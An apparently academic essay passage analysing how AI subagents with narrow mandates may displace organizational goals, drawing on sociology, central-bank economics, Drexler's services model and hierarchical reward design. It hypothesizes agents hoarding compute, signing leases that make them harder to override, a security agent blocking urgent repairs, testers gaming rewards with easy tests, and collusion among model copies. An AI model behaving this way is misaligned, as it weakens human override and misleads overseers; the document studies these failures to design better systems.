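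Another of their examples is Facit, which made mechanical calculators. Its managers told the salesmen to ask customers what they thought of electronic ones. The salesmen kept reporting that nearly all customers preferred mechanical calculators, even as the number of customers plummeted. People who preferred electronic calculators had presumably stopped buying from Facit, so the salesmen were no longer asking them.

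Neither the ice crew nor the salesmen had to value their task for its own sake. They did what their superiors asked and left out what they weren't asked about, like the coding agents in Shen and colleagues' experiment, which dropped constraints that nobody had written into their sub-tasks. Such stories call for caution because, as Starbuck and Milliken point out, people who know that something ended badly look for the mistakes they assume caused it, and usually find some. The two cases show how a narrow assignment can hide a problem, but they don't show how often this happens.

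### Officials and AI units compared

Merton's official is attached to a rule, while the purchasing agent has a subgoal, to secure as much compute as possible. The official is keenly aware of the limits of his authority, so when his goals are displaced he usually does too little, as the naturalization bureau did for Balchen. The purchasing agent does too much and hoards compute. Merton's theory therefore predicts refusals and delays better than it predicts hoarding. It would fit a security agent that blocks an urgent repair because the coding agent responsible has the wrong kind of access, but Selznick and Niskanen better explain the purchasing agent.

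The timing also differs, because an official's devotion to a rule grows over a career, and at first he may know what the rule is for, whereas a standing mandate separates the task from its purpose on the first day. If the purchasing agent's instructions never mentioned the products, it had no original goal for the mandate to displace, except for whatever the underlying model knows about why firms buy compute. Someone also chose this design, although they probably wanted only the division of work and not the idle processors. That makes the AI case easier to correct in one respect, since a developer can rewrite an agent's instructions in minutes once someone sees the need, while a memo will not change how an official feels about his rules.

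It is less clear what would hold an AI unit to its mandate when the mandate stops making sense. In Merton's account, careers and group loyalty lead to displacement because they produce discipline. An AI agent has no pension to protect and no colleagues with whom it hopes to rise, but developers can produce discipline another way, so his theory may still apply. According to Understanding Society's *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019), Simon thought executives get reliable work from their staff through training, loyalty and authority. Training a model to follow instructions may replace all three. As a margin of safety, developers may also instill more discipline than the work requires, as Merton's organizations do, because a model that often ignores its instructions is of little use to a customer. A model trained this way might keep following its role description when the person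 who wrote it would have wanted the model to stop.

However, Merton's official has become attached to particular rules, while a model trained to follow instructions should follow whatever instructions it currently has. The training that keeps the purchasing agent buying should also make it stop when the orchestrator tells it to. An agent that got its mandate through the reward used in training is a closer match to Merton's official, since it would have learned one job rather than a general habit of doing what it is told.

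Merton thought businesses could avoid some of the conflict between officials and the public because a dissatisfied client can take his trade elsewhere. The software firm's customers can do this, but its coding agents can't choose another security agent, so in this respect the units also resemble public offices, even though the firm is private. If the security agent makes the coding agents' work harder, the firm will at first see only slower work, which could have many causes, and no lost sales.

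The human cases justify some suspicion, because capable people with no wish to harm their organization have put the means before its purpose. A designer therefore can't rely on a model's capability to prevent this. But the cases don't show how often AI units would do the same, since neither Merton nor Selznick measured how common displacement is among people. Studies of officials also can't show whether a model would come to value its mandate for its own sake, as Allport's sailor valued the sea.

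They don't show that displacement is unavoidable either. Crozier, in *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, quotes with approval the sociologist Alvin Gouldner's complaint that some social scientists insist bureaucracy is inevitable instead of explaining how to mitigate it. The replication by Beyer and colleagues supports Gouldner, since at least some of the managers' narrowness came from how they were asked the question.

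## The view that narrow fixed mandates make organizations better and safer

Governments sometimes give an office a narrow goal on purpose. Many tell their central bank to keep inflation low, and they make it hard for ministers to interfere. Economists who defend this arrangement know that such a bank will at times do less for the unemployed than voters would like. Part of their reasoning carries over to an AI organization that gives its security agent a narrower goal than the organization's own.

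### A banker who minds inflation more than society does

A narrow goal solves a timing problem for central banks. Workers and firms set wages based on the inflation they expect, and the central bank acts afterwards. If prices then rise faster than expected, labor becomes cheaper for firms, they hire more, and unemployment falls for a while. A bank that cares about unemployment therefore has a reason to create a little surprise inflation every year. But wage-setters know this and build the inflation into their contracts, so prices rise faster and unemployment stays where it was.

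Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can do better by appointing a banker who does not share its preferences and puts "too large" a weight on inflation. Eijffinger and Hoeberichts (1998), in *The trade off between central bank independence and conservativeness*, give a simplified version of his model. Leaving out a constant factor, society's loss is

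*L* = π² + χ*u*².

Here π is the inflation rate, *u* is the unemployment rate, and χ measures how much society minds unemployment relative to inflation. The banker minimizes a different loss,

*I* = (1 + ε)π² + χ*u*²,

where ε is the extra weight on inflation. A banker with ε = 0 has society's preferences, and one with an infinite ε cares about inflation alone. Unemployment depends on how far inflation departs from what people expected:

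*u* = ũ − θ(π − πᵉ − μ).

In this equation, ũ is the natural rate of unemployment (the rate when there are no surprises), πᵉ is expected inflation, and θ is how strongly surprise inflation affects jobs. μ is a random shock with mean zero and variance σ², and a positive μ raises unemployment. The banker sees the shock before choosing π, but the wage-setters have to sign their contracts without knowing it.

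If ũ is 4 percent and χ and θ are both 1, average inflation is 4/(1 + ε) percent. That is 4 percent under a banker with society's preferences (ε = 0) and about 0.6 percent under a strict banker with ε = 6. Average unemployment is 4 percent under both, so the strict banker has no disadvantage so far.

The drawback is a weaker response to shocks. If a shock would raise unemployment by 8 points without any response, a banker with society's preferences lets inflation go 4 points above what people expected, which limits the rise in unemployment to 4 points. The banker with ε = 6 lets inflation go only 1 point above what people expected, so unemployment rises by 7 points.

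Apart from a constant that no banker can change, society's expected loss in this example is

ũ²/(1 + ε)² + σ²[1 + (1 + ε)²]/(2 + ε)².

The first term is the loss from average inflation, which falls as ε grows. The second is the loss from shocks, which is lowest at ε = 0 and then rises. A banker with society's preferences already responds to shocks in the best way, so raising ε slightly above zero adds almost no loss from shocks, while it reduces average inflation at once. When ε is already very large, hardly any average inflation is left to remove, and more weight mostly makes the response to shocks worse. The best extra weight is therefore positive but finite. Eijffinger, Hoeberichts and Schaling (1995), in *Optimal conservativeness in the Rogoff (1985) model*, worked out its exact value by solving a fourth-degree equation.

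The table gives the expected loss for two economies, one where a typical shock is 2 points and one where it is 8.

| Extra weight on inflation (ε) | Loss with small shocks (σ = 2) | Loss with large shocks (σ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.0 | 48.0 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 39.5 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 50.3 |
| infinite | 4.0 | 64.0 |

When shocks are small, the best extra weight on inflation is about 6, and even a banker who cares only about inflation does far better than one who shares society's preferences. When shocks are large, the best extra weight falls to about 0.9, and a banker with a weight of 6 leaves society slightly worse off than one who shares its preferences.

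The last row corresponds to a unit whose mandate is its whole goal. That row is not the best in either column, so Rogoff's result supports a unit that favors its own task only if the unit also gives some weight to everything else. In quiet times, though, a firm would hardly notice if the unit ignored everything else.

The software firm has a similar timing problem with security. Suppose the orchestrator decides about each release on its merits, and the launch date always turns out to matter more than one missing security check. The coding agents will learn to leave the checks until last. If they expect to face a security agent that gives flaws more weight than the firm does, they have a reason to do the checks early, and the firm may get safer software without many delayed launches. The argument is much weaker for the purchasing agent, because suppliers will charge more if they know it wants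 processors at nearly any price. Extra weight helps when other people or agents would otherwise exploit the decision-maker's flexibility, and not every important job meets that condition.

A designer also can't judge how strong a mandate is from its wording. Eijffinger and Hoeberichts represent a bank's independence by γ, its share of influence over policy, which ranges from 0 to 1, with the government holding the rest. They find that only the product γε matters. A banker with ε = 12 and half the influence has the same effect as one with ε = 6 and full control. A harshly worded security mandate may therefore work well while the orchestrator has a large say in each decision, but become too strong if the firm gives the agent full control without rewriting the mandate.

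### Overriding the mandate at a price

In 1992 Susanne Lohmann proposed a way to keep the strict banker and limit the damage from large shocks. The government appoints him but can override him if it accepts a fixed penalty, such as political embarrassment. In ordinary times, overriding him would gain the government too little to justify the penalty. After an extreme shock the gain would be large enough, and the banker knows this, so he gives way just far enough that overriding him is no longer worthwhile.

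Take the banker with ε = 6 again, and the shock of 8 points. Left alone, he sets inflation at about 1.6 percent while unemployment reaches 11 percent, and society's loss is 123. Once wages are fixed, society would prefer inflation of about 6.3 percent, which would reduce the loss to 79. If overriding him costs 20, the government would do it for a gain of 44. The banker therefore raises inflation to about 3.1 percent, the point at which the government would gain only 20. After a shock of 1 point the government would gain less than 9 by stepping in, and he can follow his own judgment. (These figures hold expected inflation fixed. Wage-setters would really foresee some of this and expect slightly more inflation.)

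Overriding the banker has to be hard enough to matter. If it were easy, the banker would have to follow society's preferences every time, and the old temptation would return. In an AI organization, an orchestrator can overrule a unit with a single message, so the firm would have to make overriding harder, perhaps by requiring the orchestrator to get a person's approval or to write down a reason that a person will later read. With such a rule, the security agent could stop most hurried releases but would have to let through an urgent repair during an outage.

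Looking back on this work in *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*, Rogoff (2021) calls the conflict between credibility and flexibility fundamental in any realistic model. He thinks central banks were too slow to use an escape clause in the 2008 financial crisis, and that this helped make the recession deeper and longer. As another warning, he cites Milton Friedman, who wanted the US constitution to fix the growth rate of the money supply but did not foresee how much payment systems would change and destabilize the demand for money. The software firm's mandate to hold exactly 100 processors became outdated in much the same way.

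The historical record gives narrow mandates some support. Rogoff notes that 45 countries had inflation above 40 percent in 1992, and that inflation has since fallen almost everywhere as governments made their central banks more independent. He concedes that cheap Chinese imports and computers helped, but thinks the timing in different countries points mainly to independence. The timing could mislead, since a country tired of inflation may take other measures at the same time as it frees its central bank. In a keynote speech published by the Atlanta Fed (2022), Rogoff also described the view that pressure to pursue environmental and social aims distracted the US Federal Reserve when inflation came back in 2021.

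*Rogoff's Conservative Central Banker Restored*, by Herrendorf and Lockwood, argues that a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does can still be worth appointing, even when the government can also use inflation targets and contracts that penalize the banker for each point of inflation. In their model, wage-setters learn something about the coming shock before they sign wage contracts, so the temptation to inflate varies from one occasion to the next. If the banker's contract, written in advance, can't remove all of that variation, extra weight on inflation helps with the remainder. For an AI organization, this means that better-written incentives reduce the need for a one-sided unit but don't always remove it.

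### What the economics takes for granted

All of these results assume that the designer chose the mandate's strength well. In the example's large-shock economy, the wrong choice was worse than no special mandate. There is little evidence that real designers choose as the theory recommends. Eijffinger and Hoeberichts tested four factors that should determine how independent and strict a central bank is, using data from nineteen industrial countries between 1960 and 1993. Only the benefit of surprise inflation had a statistically significant effect, and the size of shocks did not. They also point out that countries seldom change their central bank laws, while the conditions that should determine those laws change often.

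The models also assume that the mandate holder can't expand its own means. Rogoff's banker chooses only the inflation rate, and he can't use it to lengthen his term or make himself harder to overrule. The purchasing agent can make its decisions harder to overrule without any wish for power. If it signs three-year leases because they are cheaper per month, its decisions become expensive to cancel, which raises the cost of the override that was supposed to restrain it. A designer who wanted Lohmann's arrangement would have to prevent the agent from signing long leases, or at least count the expense of cancelling them as part of the override cost.

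Even central banks fit this assumption imperfectly. Rogoff complains that they have taken on large purchases of government debt, a fiscal policy task that finance ministries could carry out themselves. But a legislature can rewrite a central bank's charter through a public process.

### Two advocates instead of one balanced adviser

A narrow goal can also help an organization find things out. In many courts, a judge hears one lawyer for each side instead of sending out a single neutral investigator. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explain in *Advocates* why this can be the cheaper way to gather information. Their argument assumes that an employer can reward people for the resulting decision but not directly for the effort they put into their research.

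Suppose the software firm plans to release a new version to a tenth of its customers. The orchestrator will hold the release back if it hears only that the version has a serious security flaw, and will release it to everyone if it hears only that customers urgently need it. If it hears both or neither, it will keep to the plan. The firm could ask one reviewer to look into both questions, but a reviewer who finds both a flaw and an urgent need leaves the plan unchanged, just like a reviewer who did no work. Rewarding changes to the plan would therefore penalize the reviewer for finding both, while rewarding an unchanged plan would let the reviewer earn the reward by doing nothing.

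Suppose each search costs the searcher 1 and has a 40 percent chance of finding evidence. A reviewer who makes one search changes the plan 40 percent of the time. Making both searches changes the plan only when exactly one succeeds, which happens 48 percent of the time. The second search adds 8 percentage points, so the reward for a change must be at least 1/0.08 = 12.5 to justify making it. At that reward, the firm expects to pay 0.48 × 12.5 = 6 for work that costs the reviewer 2.

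Now the firm uses two advocates. It pays a security advocate if it holds the release back and a product advocate if it releases to everyone. Each is paid only when its own search succeeds and the other advocate fails, so an advocate that doesn't search is never paid. If both search, each has a 24 percent chance of being paid. A reward of about 4.17 is enough to persuade each to search, and the firm expects to pay 2 in total. If each search had at least a 50 percent chance of success, no reward for changing the plan would persuade the single reviewer to make the second search, but the two advocates would still make theirs.

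*Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to contracts that pay for evidence rather than decisions, which would let an employer reward a single reviewer for each finding. It concludes that even then, partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially when each argues for a side. This is the economic result that most favors giving a unit its own goal. A security agent that already cares about finding flaws presumably needs less incentive to look for them.

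AI agents don't need wages, but a similar problem arises when a developer trains them with rewards. If the developer scores a reviewer only on the final decision, training may teach it to stop after one search. The problem is smaller if the developer can check the search, and software records far more of an agent's work than employers usually see of their employees' work. A reviewer that follows the instruction to investigate both sides would not need an opponent.

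Advocates have a reason to hide evidence that helps the other side. In the release dispute, perhaps only the security agent can read the intrusion logs. If the logs show that a reported flaw is harmless, the product agent can't find out and the orchestrator may never hear of it. The firm can reduce the problem by giving both units access to the same records, though a security agent would have some good reasons to object. Neither advocate represents interests outside the dispute, such as the cost of running two versions of the software. The rivalry may also keep each unit from growing too much, which is a separate benefit from finding evidence.

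More importantly, advocates argue their case to someone else, who decides. The security agent in this example submits evidence to an orchestrator that has no stake in either side. A purchasing agent that can sign leases on its own authority has an advocate's narrow goal but decides for itself, and *Advocates* gives no reason to think this works well.

### Services with bounded tasks

The economists ask whether a narrow goal serves the organization better, and the engineer Eric Drexler adds an argument about safety. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes thinking of very capable AI as a large collection of services, such as translating a text, designing a part or testing another service. He objects to the common picture of it as one mind pursuing one broad goal. Together, the services could do anything a general intelligence could do, including developing new services, without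 any single service having to do the whole job.

Drexler first argues that a machine translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it has received. Making it more intelligent would improve the translation without enlarging the goal. Gathering resources or protecting itself for the future would waste effort, because the task ends once the sentence is translated. He accepts that such means serve many goals, but only goals of indefinite scope and duration, and he thinks people can divide nearly all practical work into tasks that end.

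He then argues that combining services does not automatically create a single agent with a broad goal. There is no standard way to combine the preferences of several agents into one set, and even perfectly rational agents can reach an outcome that all of them would like to change. Services can also work against each other, as when one proposes a plan and another criticizes it. A client can consult the critic without the proposer, which would make no sense if they were one agent.

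Drexler foresees something close to the software firm's support units. He says the convergent means that Bostrom lists, including self-preservation and resource acquisition, will appear in a system of services, sometimes as services that people intended. In his account, security services are largely separate from the functions they protect, and they make it possible to upgrade or replace software as well as preserve it. He counts "supplying necessary resources" among the tasks that people can bound. The system as a whole may tend to gather resources, but he compares this to the tendencies of a global economy, which has no single will.

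A service with a narrow task can still have broad knowledge. A good translator may need to know history, chemistry and what makes people angry, and Drexler expects translation systems to use such knowledge safely. His scheme limits the task, so an agent may know a great deal about customers without being responsible for them. That weakens one objection to specialized units, since a purchasing agent can see the sales figures even though its job is small.

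Drexler also argues that strong pressure to do one task efficiently should remove abilities and plans that the task doesn't need, which reverses a familiar worry about powerful optimization. Similarly, a race car can't carry a busload of passengers, because its designers removed everything that would slow it down. But he says the objective has to be bounded in space, time and scope, and the system's score has to go down for both the resources it uses and its side effects.

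The purchasing agent's standing mandate meets few of these conditions. Its subject is narrow, but it has no limit in time or amount, and it doesn't penalize the agent for the resources it takes. Drexler himself recalls an example from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, in which a machine could turn everything it can reach into chess-playing machinery in order to play the best possible chess. The example resembles Yudkowsky's Riemann case. A mandate's narrow subject is a poor guide to how far its holder will go. The safety argument therefore applies much better to an order for 100 processors by the end of the month than to a permanent duty to secure compute.

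The firm could replace the standing mandate with a series of such orders, but the orchestrator would then have to review the need for compute every month. Manager programs in feudal reinforcement learning similarly set subgoals for worker programs. Drexler would presumably make the monthly review another bounded task, which is reasonable as long as something reliably starts it each month. Long-term responsibility for having enough compute would move from the purchasing agent to the orchestrator or its schedule, alongside the information about what the compute is for.

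Drexler does not promise that services will be safe. He writes that unintended agent-like behavior must be a real concern, and that autonomous corporations using broad knowledge to maximize profit without constraint could create enormous risks. The software firm would come close to fitting that description if the orchestrator's own goal were to earn as much as possible.

### What developers have built since 2025

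AI developers have adopted the division of work into tasks. In June 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent divides a question among subagents that search for their part and report back. On the company's internal test, this system did about 90 percent better than a single agent, but it also used much more computing, so the division of labor doesn't explain all of the improvement. Ending a task keeps an agent from pursuing it forever, but it doesn't restore a constraint that was missing from the start. The software teams that Shen and colleagues built also worked on tickets that end, and their agents still left out safeguards that nobody had written into the tickets.

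Drexler expected efficiency to favor systems with only the abilities their tasks need, but developers now often make specialists by giving one general model different prompts and tools. This weakens one of his safeguards against collusion. Drexler lists conditions that make it easier for AI systems to collude against their users, among them similar histories and objectives, and repeated decisions that they can all observe. Several copies of one model that work on the same codebase for months meet more of these conditions than the varied, memory-free services he recommends.

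Some jobs have also become longer and broader than Drexler's translation example. In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month, choosing the stock, setting prices and answering customers. A firm has reason to keep an agent in such a post because the agent can build up notes on suppliers and customers that a new one would lack. The firm could save those notes in a shared file and still start a new purchasing agent for each order, with an amount, a price limit and an end date. That would keep most of the experience and come closer to Drexler's bounded service, but the firm would have to decide each time whether to place another order.

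## How much the whole loses when each part is rewarded for its own subgoal

An order with an amount and an end date limits how long a purchasing agent can keep buying, but the agent may still fill the order in a way that hurts the rest of the firm. Reinforcement learning offers a way to measure this loss, at least in simple cases, because it assigns numbers to both the subgoal and the result for the whole. A reward is a number that a learning agent receives after it acts and tries to maximize over time. A policy is a rule that gives the agent an action for every situation it may meet. The loss is the drop in the system's total reward when each part follows the best policy for its own subgoal.

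### A worker that learns only to obey

Dayan and Hinton (1993), in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, modeled a learning system on a feudal fiefdom because they wanted an extreme form of control. Managers set subgoals for workers, who may have workers of their own. Under their "reward hiding" rule, a manager rewards a worker for reaching its subgoal even if this does nothing for the manager's goal. A worker that misses its subgoal gets no reward, even if it happens to achieve what the manager wanted. Under "information hiding", the worker doesn't know what task its manager received from above, and the level above doesn't know how the manager got the task done. The manager must still know what counts as reaching a subgoal and the cost of reaching it.

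Reward hiding lets a worker learn even when its manager's orders are mistaken. Early in training, the system has not yet found the goal, so the manager's orders are often pointless, but the worker still gets better at carrying out orders.

Dayan and Hinton tested this in a maze of 32 by 32 squares with a goal in an unknown place. They divided the maze into quarters, divided each quarter again, and so on, and put a manager in charge of each area. A manager could give an order to move north, south, east or west into a neighboring area, or to search the current one. They compared this feudal system with ordinary Q-learning, in which a single learner estimates the value of each move from each square. The feudal system was slower at first because it had to learn which orders were impossible. Later it learned much faster than the single learner, because one high-level order could send it straight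 to a distant part of the maze. The same pattern appeared when they moved the goal. They warn that they made little effort to tune either system, so the size of the advantage means little.

The experiment also showed some losses. In one square, the way the areas divided the maze led the trained system to move north when south would have been better. Workers also had to learn to carry out every order their manager might give, including useless ones. Dayan and Hinton add that a worker could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager if it knew the higher goal. But if every worker had to consider the higher goals, each would face the whole problem, and the advantage of dividing it would be lost.

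The workers' blind obedience did limited harm in the maze because their managers kept learning. Each manager had to satisfy the level above, so it had a reason to stop giving orders that didn't help, and it chose a new order whenever the agent entered another of its areas. A unit with a standing mandate lacks this correction because no manager revises its order.

Some later systems weaken reward hiding. In *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a worker's reward is its manager's "advantage", which measures how much better the manager did than expected. A worker that reaches a useless subgoal therefore earns little, but its training now also depends on how well the manager can estimate its own results.

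### Two doors

Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, defined the loss from local rewards exactly. In his method, MAXQ, a programmer splits a task into subtasks and specifies when each one ends, which actions it may use, and how desirable each possible end state is. In one of his examples, a taxi's subtasks include "get the passenger" and "deliver the passenger". Both can use a third subtask, "navigate to this place", so the system only has to learn to navigate once.

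A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the most total reward of all the policies that the programmer's division of the task allows. It is recursively optimal if the policy for each subtask is the best one for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it. MAXQ is designed to find only a recursively optimal policy.

Dietterich illustrates the difference with a robot that has to leave a room and reach a goal outside. In a version with simple numbers, door A is 3 steps from the robot and 10 from the goal, while door B is 5 steps from the robot and 4 from the goal. If the first subtask is rewarded only for leaving the room quickly, the robot takes door A, and the whole trip takes 13 steps instead of the 9 it would take through door B. Each subtask follows the shortest path from where it starts, but the whole trip is 4 steps longer than necessary.

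The programmer can correct this by adding a penalty of 6 steps to door A. The total for A is then 3 + 6 = 9 and the total for B is 5, so the subtask sends the robot to B. Six is the right penalty because the robot has 10 steps left after door A and 4 after door B. Any penalty above 2 would work from this square, but a wrong one fails from other squares in the room. From a square 2 steps from A and 6 from B, the whole trip takes 12 steps through A and 10 through B, but a penalty of 3 would still send the robot to A. From a square 1 step from A and 9 from B, the trip through A is 2 steps shorter, but a penalty of 10 would send the robot to B.

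Whoever sets the penalty must know how far the goal is from both doors, which is information about the part of the task outside the subtask. The penalty also goes out of date when the goal moves. Suppose door A is now 4 steps from the goal and door B is 10. From the first square, the shortest trip is 7 steps, through A. The old penalty sends the robot through B, which takes 15 steps, whereas with no penalty it would have gone through A.

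Dietterich says the programmer has to guess these values, and he describes two ways to compute them. Thomas Dean and Shieu-Hong Lin start with guesses, solve all the subtasks, revise the guesses based on the results, and repeat. This converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but may take as long as solving the whole task without dividing it. Ronald Parr's method prepares policies for many possible sets of values, which is also slow. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) notes that adding the relevant facts to a MAXQ subtask can also make it hierarchically optimal. The room subtask could receive the goal's location, for example, but what it learned would then be harder to reuse for other trips.

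The loss has no general upper limit. If door A left the robot 1,000 steps from the goal, a subtask without a penalty would still send it through that door. Dietterich describes a case in which the robot never reaches the goal because the subtask for the goal's room also counts as finished when the robot leaves that room. From most squares, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot walks back into the first room. The first room's subtask then sends it out again, and the robot moves between the rooms forever. A similar loop could occur in a software firm if a security agent shut down any server with an unusual setup and a reliability agent restarted any server that was down.

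But Dietterich points out that a subtask causes no loss when it can end in only one state. For example, the taxi always finishes fetching the passenger in the same place, with him aboard. His experiments also give some support to simple subgoals. He usually gave every successful ending the same value and every failure a large penalty, and he reports that this worked very well on the problems he tried. When subtasks could ignore irrelevant facts, MAXQ learned much faster than ordinary Q-learning.

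A designer can therefore ask whether each job can be done in several ways that affect the rest of the firm differently. The purchasing agent can secure 100 processors on a monthly contract or a three-year lease, and the lease leaves the firm with much less freedom next year. Checking a backup file for errors involves no comparable choice.

### Paying each agent for the difference it makes

MAXQ deals with subtasks that follow one another, but the firm's units all work at once. Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, ask what reward each agent in such a group should receive so that the group as a whole does well. Let *G* be the result for the whole, *a* the action of one agent and *b* the actions of all the others. The agent's private reward *g* is aligned with the whole if, for any two actions *a* and *a*′ open to it,

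*g*(*a*′, *b*) > *g*(*a*, *b*) exactly when *G*(*a*′, *b*) > *G*(*a*, *b*).

In what Wolpert and Tumer call a "factored" group, no agent can improve its own reward by making a change that harms the whole.

The easiest way to meet the condition is to give every agent *G* itself. A company does something similar when it pays its employees in stock options. But as Wolpert and Tumer point out, this works better in small companies, because in a large one an employee can hardly see how his work moves the share price. They propose a difference reward instead:

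*D*(*a*, *b*) = *G*(*a*, *b*) − *G*(*c*, *b*).

Here *c* is a fixed default action, often doing nothing. The agent receives the whole's result minus what the result would have been without it. Wolpert and Tumer call this the "Wonderful Life Utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees his town as it would be if he had never been born. The subtracted term doesn't depend on what the agent does, so changing the agent's action changes *D* and *G* by the same amount. The difference reward therefore always meets the condition. It also removes much of the variation that other agents cause.

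Suppose that each month the firm's customers bring in $10,000 and attackers try to break in 100 times, with each successful attempt costing the firm $50. Without a security agent, every attempt succeeds and the firm is left with $5,000. A mild access rule stops 90 attempts and turns away 1 percent of customers, while a strict one stops 99 and turns away 20 percent. In a busy month, when customers would bring in $13,000, the firm would be left with $8,000 without the agent.

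| Rule and month | Attempts stopped | Firm's result | Result without the agent | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild, ordinary month | 90 | $9,400 | $5,000 | $4,400 |
| Strict, ordinary month | 99 | $7,950 | $5,000 | $2,950 |
| Strict, busy month | 99 | $10,350 | $8,000 | $2,350 |

An agent rewarded for stopping attacks prefers the strict rule, which costs the firm $1,450 in an ordinary month. An agent whose reward is the firm's result might also come to prefer the strict rule if it tried the mild rule in an ordinary month and the strict one in a busy month. The difference reward favors the mild rule in both comparisons.

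Wolpert and Tumer tested their rewards in a game in which each player chooses which night or nights of the week to go to a bar, and everyone enjoys it less if the bar is too empty or too full. When every player's reward was the total enjoyment, performance got worse as the number of players grew. With a difference reward that compared a player's choice with an average night, the group quickly reached the best possible result. Comparing the choice with staying home worked somewhat less well. Comparing it with going every night did poorly when players went out only once or twice a week, even though that reward was also aligned with total enjoyment. Alignment is not enough, because the agent also has to be able to learn from its reward.

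In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert ran a harder test. Each agent decided whether to include one inaccurate measuring device in a set, with the aim of making the devices' errors cancel out. With 100 agents, those rewarded for the overall result had trouble learning, while those given a difference reward based on their average action did best. With 1,000 agents, the difference reward did up to twenty times better than a simple search.

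### The three mandates under this condition

Whether a mandate meets Wolpert and Tumer's condition depends on both its wording and what its holder can do. Rewarding the reliability agent for preventing outages fails the condition if the agent can stop software updates that the firm needs. If the agent can only choose where to put backup servers, and every location costs the same, fewer outages are better for the firm and the mandate passes. The security mandate fails in the table because the agent can turn customers away, but it would pass if the agent could only choose between two equally expensive scanners that don't affect customers. Rewarding the purchasing agent for each processor it buys passes only until one more processor costs more than it brings in.

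This supports narrowing an agent's permissions more than narrowing its goals. A firm that can't write a well-aligned reward may still be able to remove the actions that raise the agent's reward but hurt the firm's result.

However, the condition covers only one agent's change at a time. Suppose the firm could gain $500 by moving to a new kind of processor, at a cost of $100 for the lease and $100 for rewriting the software. Neither step brings in anything without the other. With difference rewards, the purchasing agent loses by leasing the processors alone and the coding agent loses by rewriting the software alone, so both may do nothing, and the firm misses a net gain of $300. An orchestrator that can direct both agents could make the change.

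The difference reward also depends on what the result would have been without the agent, which nobody observes. In the bar game, a player who chooses one night and compares it with staying home needs to know only how many people came that night, because his absence would not have changed the other nights. The firm would have to estimate which attacks would have succeeded and how many customers would have stayed, which is hard without a model of much of the business. The programmer needed the same kind of knowledge to put the right charge on door A.

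Wolpert and Lawson (2001), in *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics*, simulated groups of 50 agents and found that some slightly misaligned rewards consistently beat aligned ones, because they made each agent's own effect easier to detect. This is a point in favor of narrow mandates. But Wolpert and Lawson derived their rewards from the result for the whole, so those rewards depart from it much less than a reward for blocked attacks does.

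### Rewards for teams of language models

Researchers now face the same choice when they train language models to work in teams. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) gives each agent a reward for its own role plus the team's reward multiplied by a weight α. In a team of a coder and a tester, the team's reward is the share of trusted tests that the finished program passes. The tester's own reward depends on how often a correct program passes the tests that the tester writes. This penalizes wrong tests, but a tester could score well by writing tests so easy that any program would pass them.

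Suppose a tester's reward is its own score plus α times the team's score. Easier tests raise the tester's score from 0.9 to 1, but the bugs they miss lower the team's score from 0.8 to 0.6. The tester gains 0.1 and loses 0.2α, so it has a reason to write good tests only if α is above 0.5. To choose a safe α, the designer needs to know roughly how much the tester's shortcuts would hurt the team's score.

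*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies the idea of a difference reward to two language models that work one after the other on mathematics problems. According to the paper, a shared reward can encourage free-riding because an agent that contributed nothing is still rewarded for a correct answer. The method compares the team's result with its result without one of the agents. This often improved the team's results, but the gains varied between models and datasets.

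The missing figure is easier to get for teams of language models, because a program can return to a saved point in their written record and continue from there. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) uses this to try several alternatives at one turn and run each to the end of the task. But the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) points out that such comparisons take more computation as the number of messages and the length of the record grow. A firm also can't make this kind of comparison by rerunning last month with real customers.

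*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes dividing a successful result with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages what an agent adds to every possible smaller team. The shares add up to the total, which difference rewards generally don't. But an agent can get a larger share for an action that doesn't help its actual team. Suppose an agent with one partner can take either of two actions. The first would add 10 if the agent worked alone and nothing with the partner, while the second would add nothing alone and 2 with the partner. The agent's Shapley value is 5 for the first action and 1 for the second. The proposal is theoretical and leaves experiments to future work.

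In *Avalon-M1*, the largest recent test in this area, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a "CEO" agent and up to eight specialists as copies of one model. The CEO writes a role description for each specialist, such as "Data Engineer", but every agent learns from the organization's total reward, so agents can specialize without being rewarded individually. According to Zarov and colleagues, the developers of the model Kimi K2.5 trained only the orchestrator and left its subagents unchanged, because they found it unclear how much credit each agent deserved and found training unstable.

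Training with the shared reward raised average scores on 16 benchmarks outside the training set from 46.3 to 51.8 percent over 200 steps. After training, an organization with eight specialists beat a single copy of the model on 12 of the 16 benchmarks and scored 3.6 points higher on average across all 16. Much of this gain came from extra computation, since a single agent that produced as much text achieved about four fifths of it, though it took about three times as long. The organization did worse than the single agent on two of the three software benchmarks.

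These results are consistent with Wolpert and Tumer's finding that the problems with shared rewards grew with the size of the group. Zarov and colleagues had at most nine agents, all sharing one set of weights, so training in every role updated the same model. They didn't train a comparable organization on separate role rewards, so their results show that a shared reward can work, but not how much performance would have been lost with separate ones.

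Even this shared reward encouraged hiring specialists, which is only a means to an end. Zarov and colleagues gave each organization a hiring limit and penalized it for hiring fewer specialists than the limit allowed, because they wanted the model to learn to work in an organization. This may be sensible during training, but an organization that keeps hiring up to its limit afterwards might hire specialists it doesn't need.

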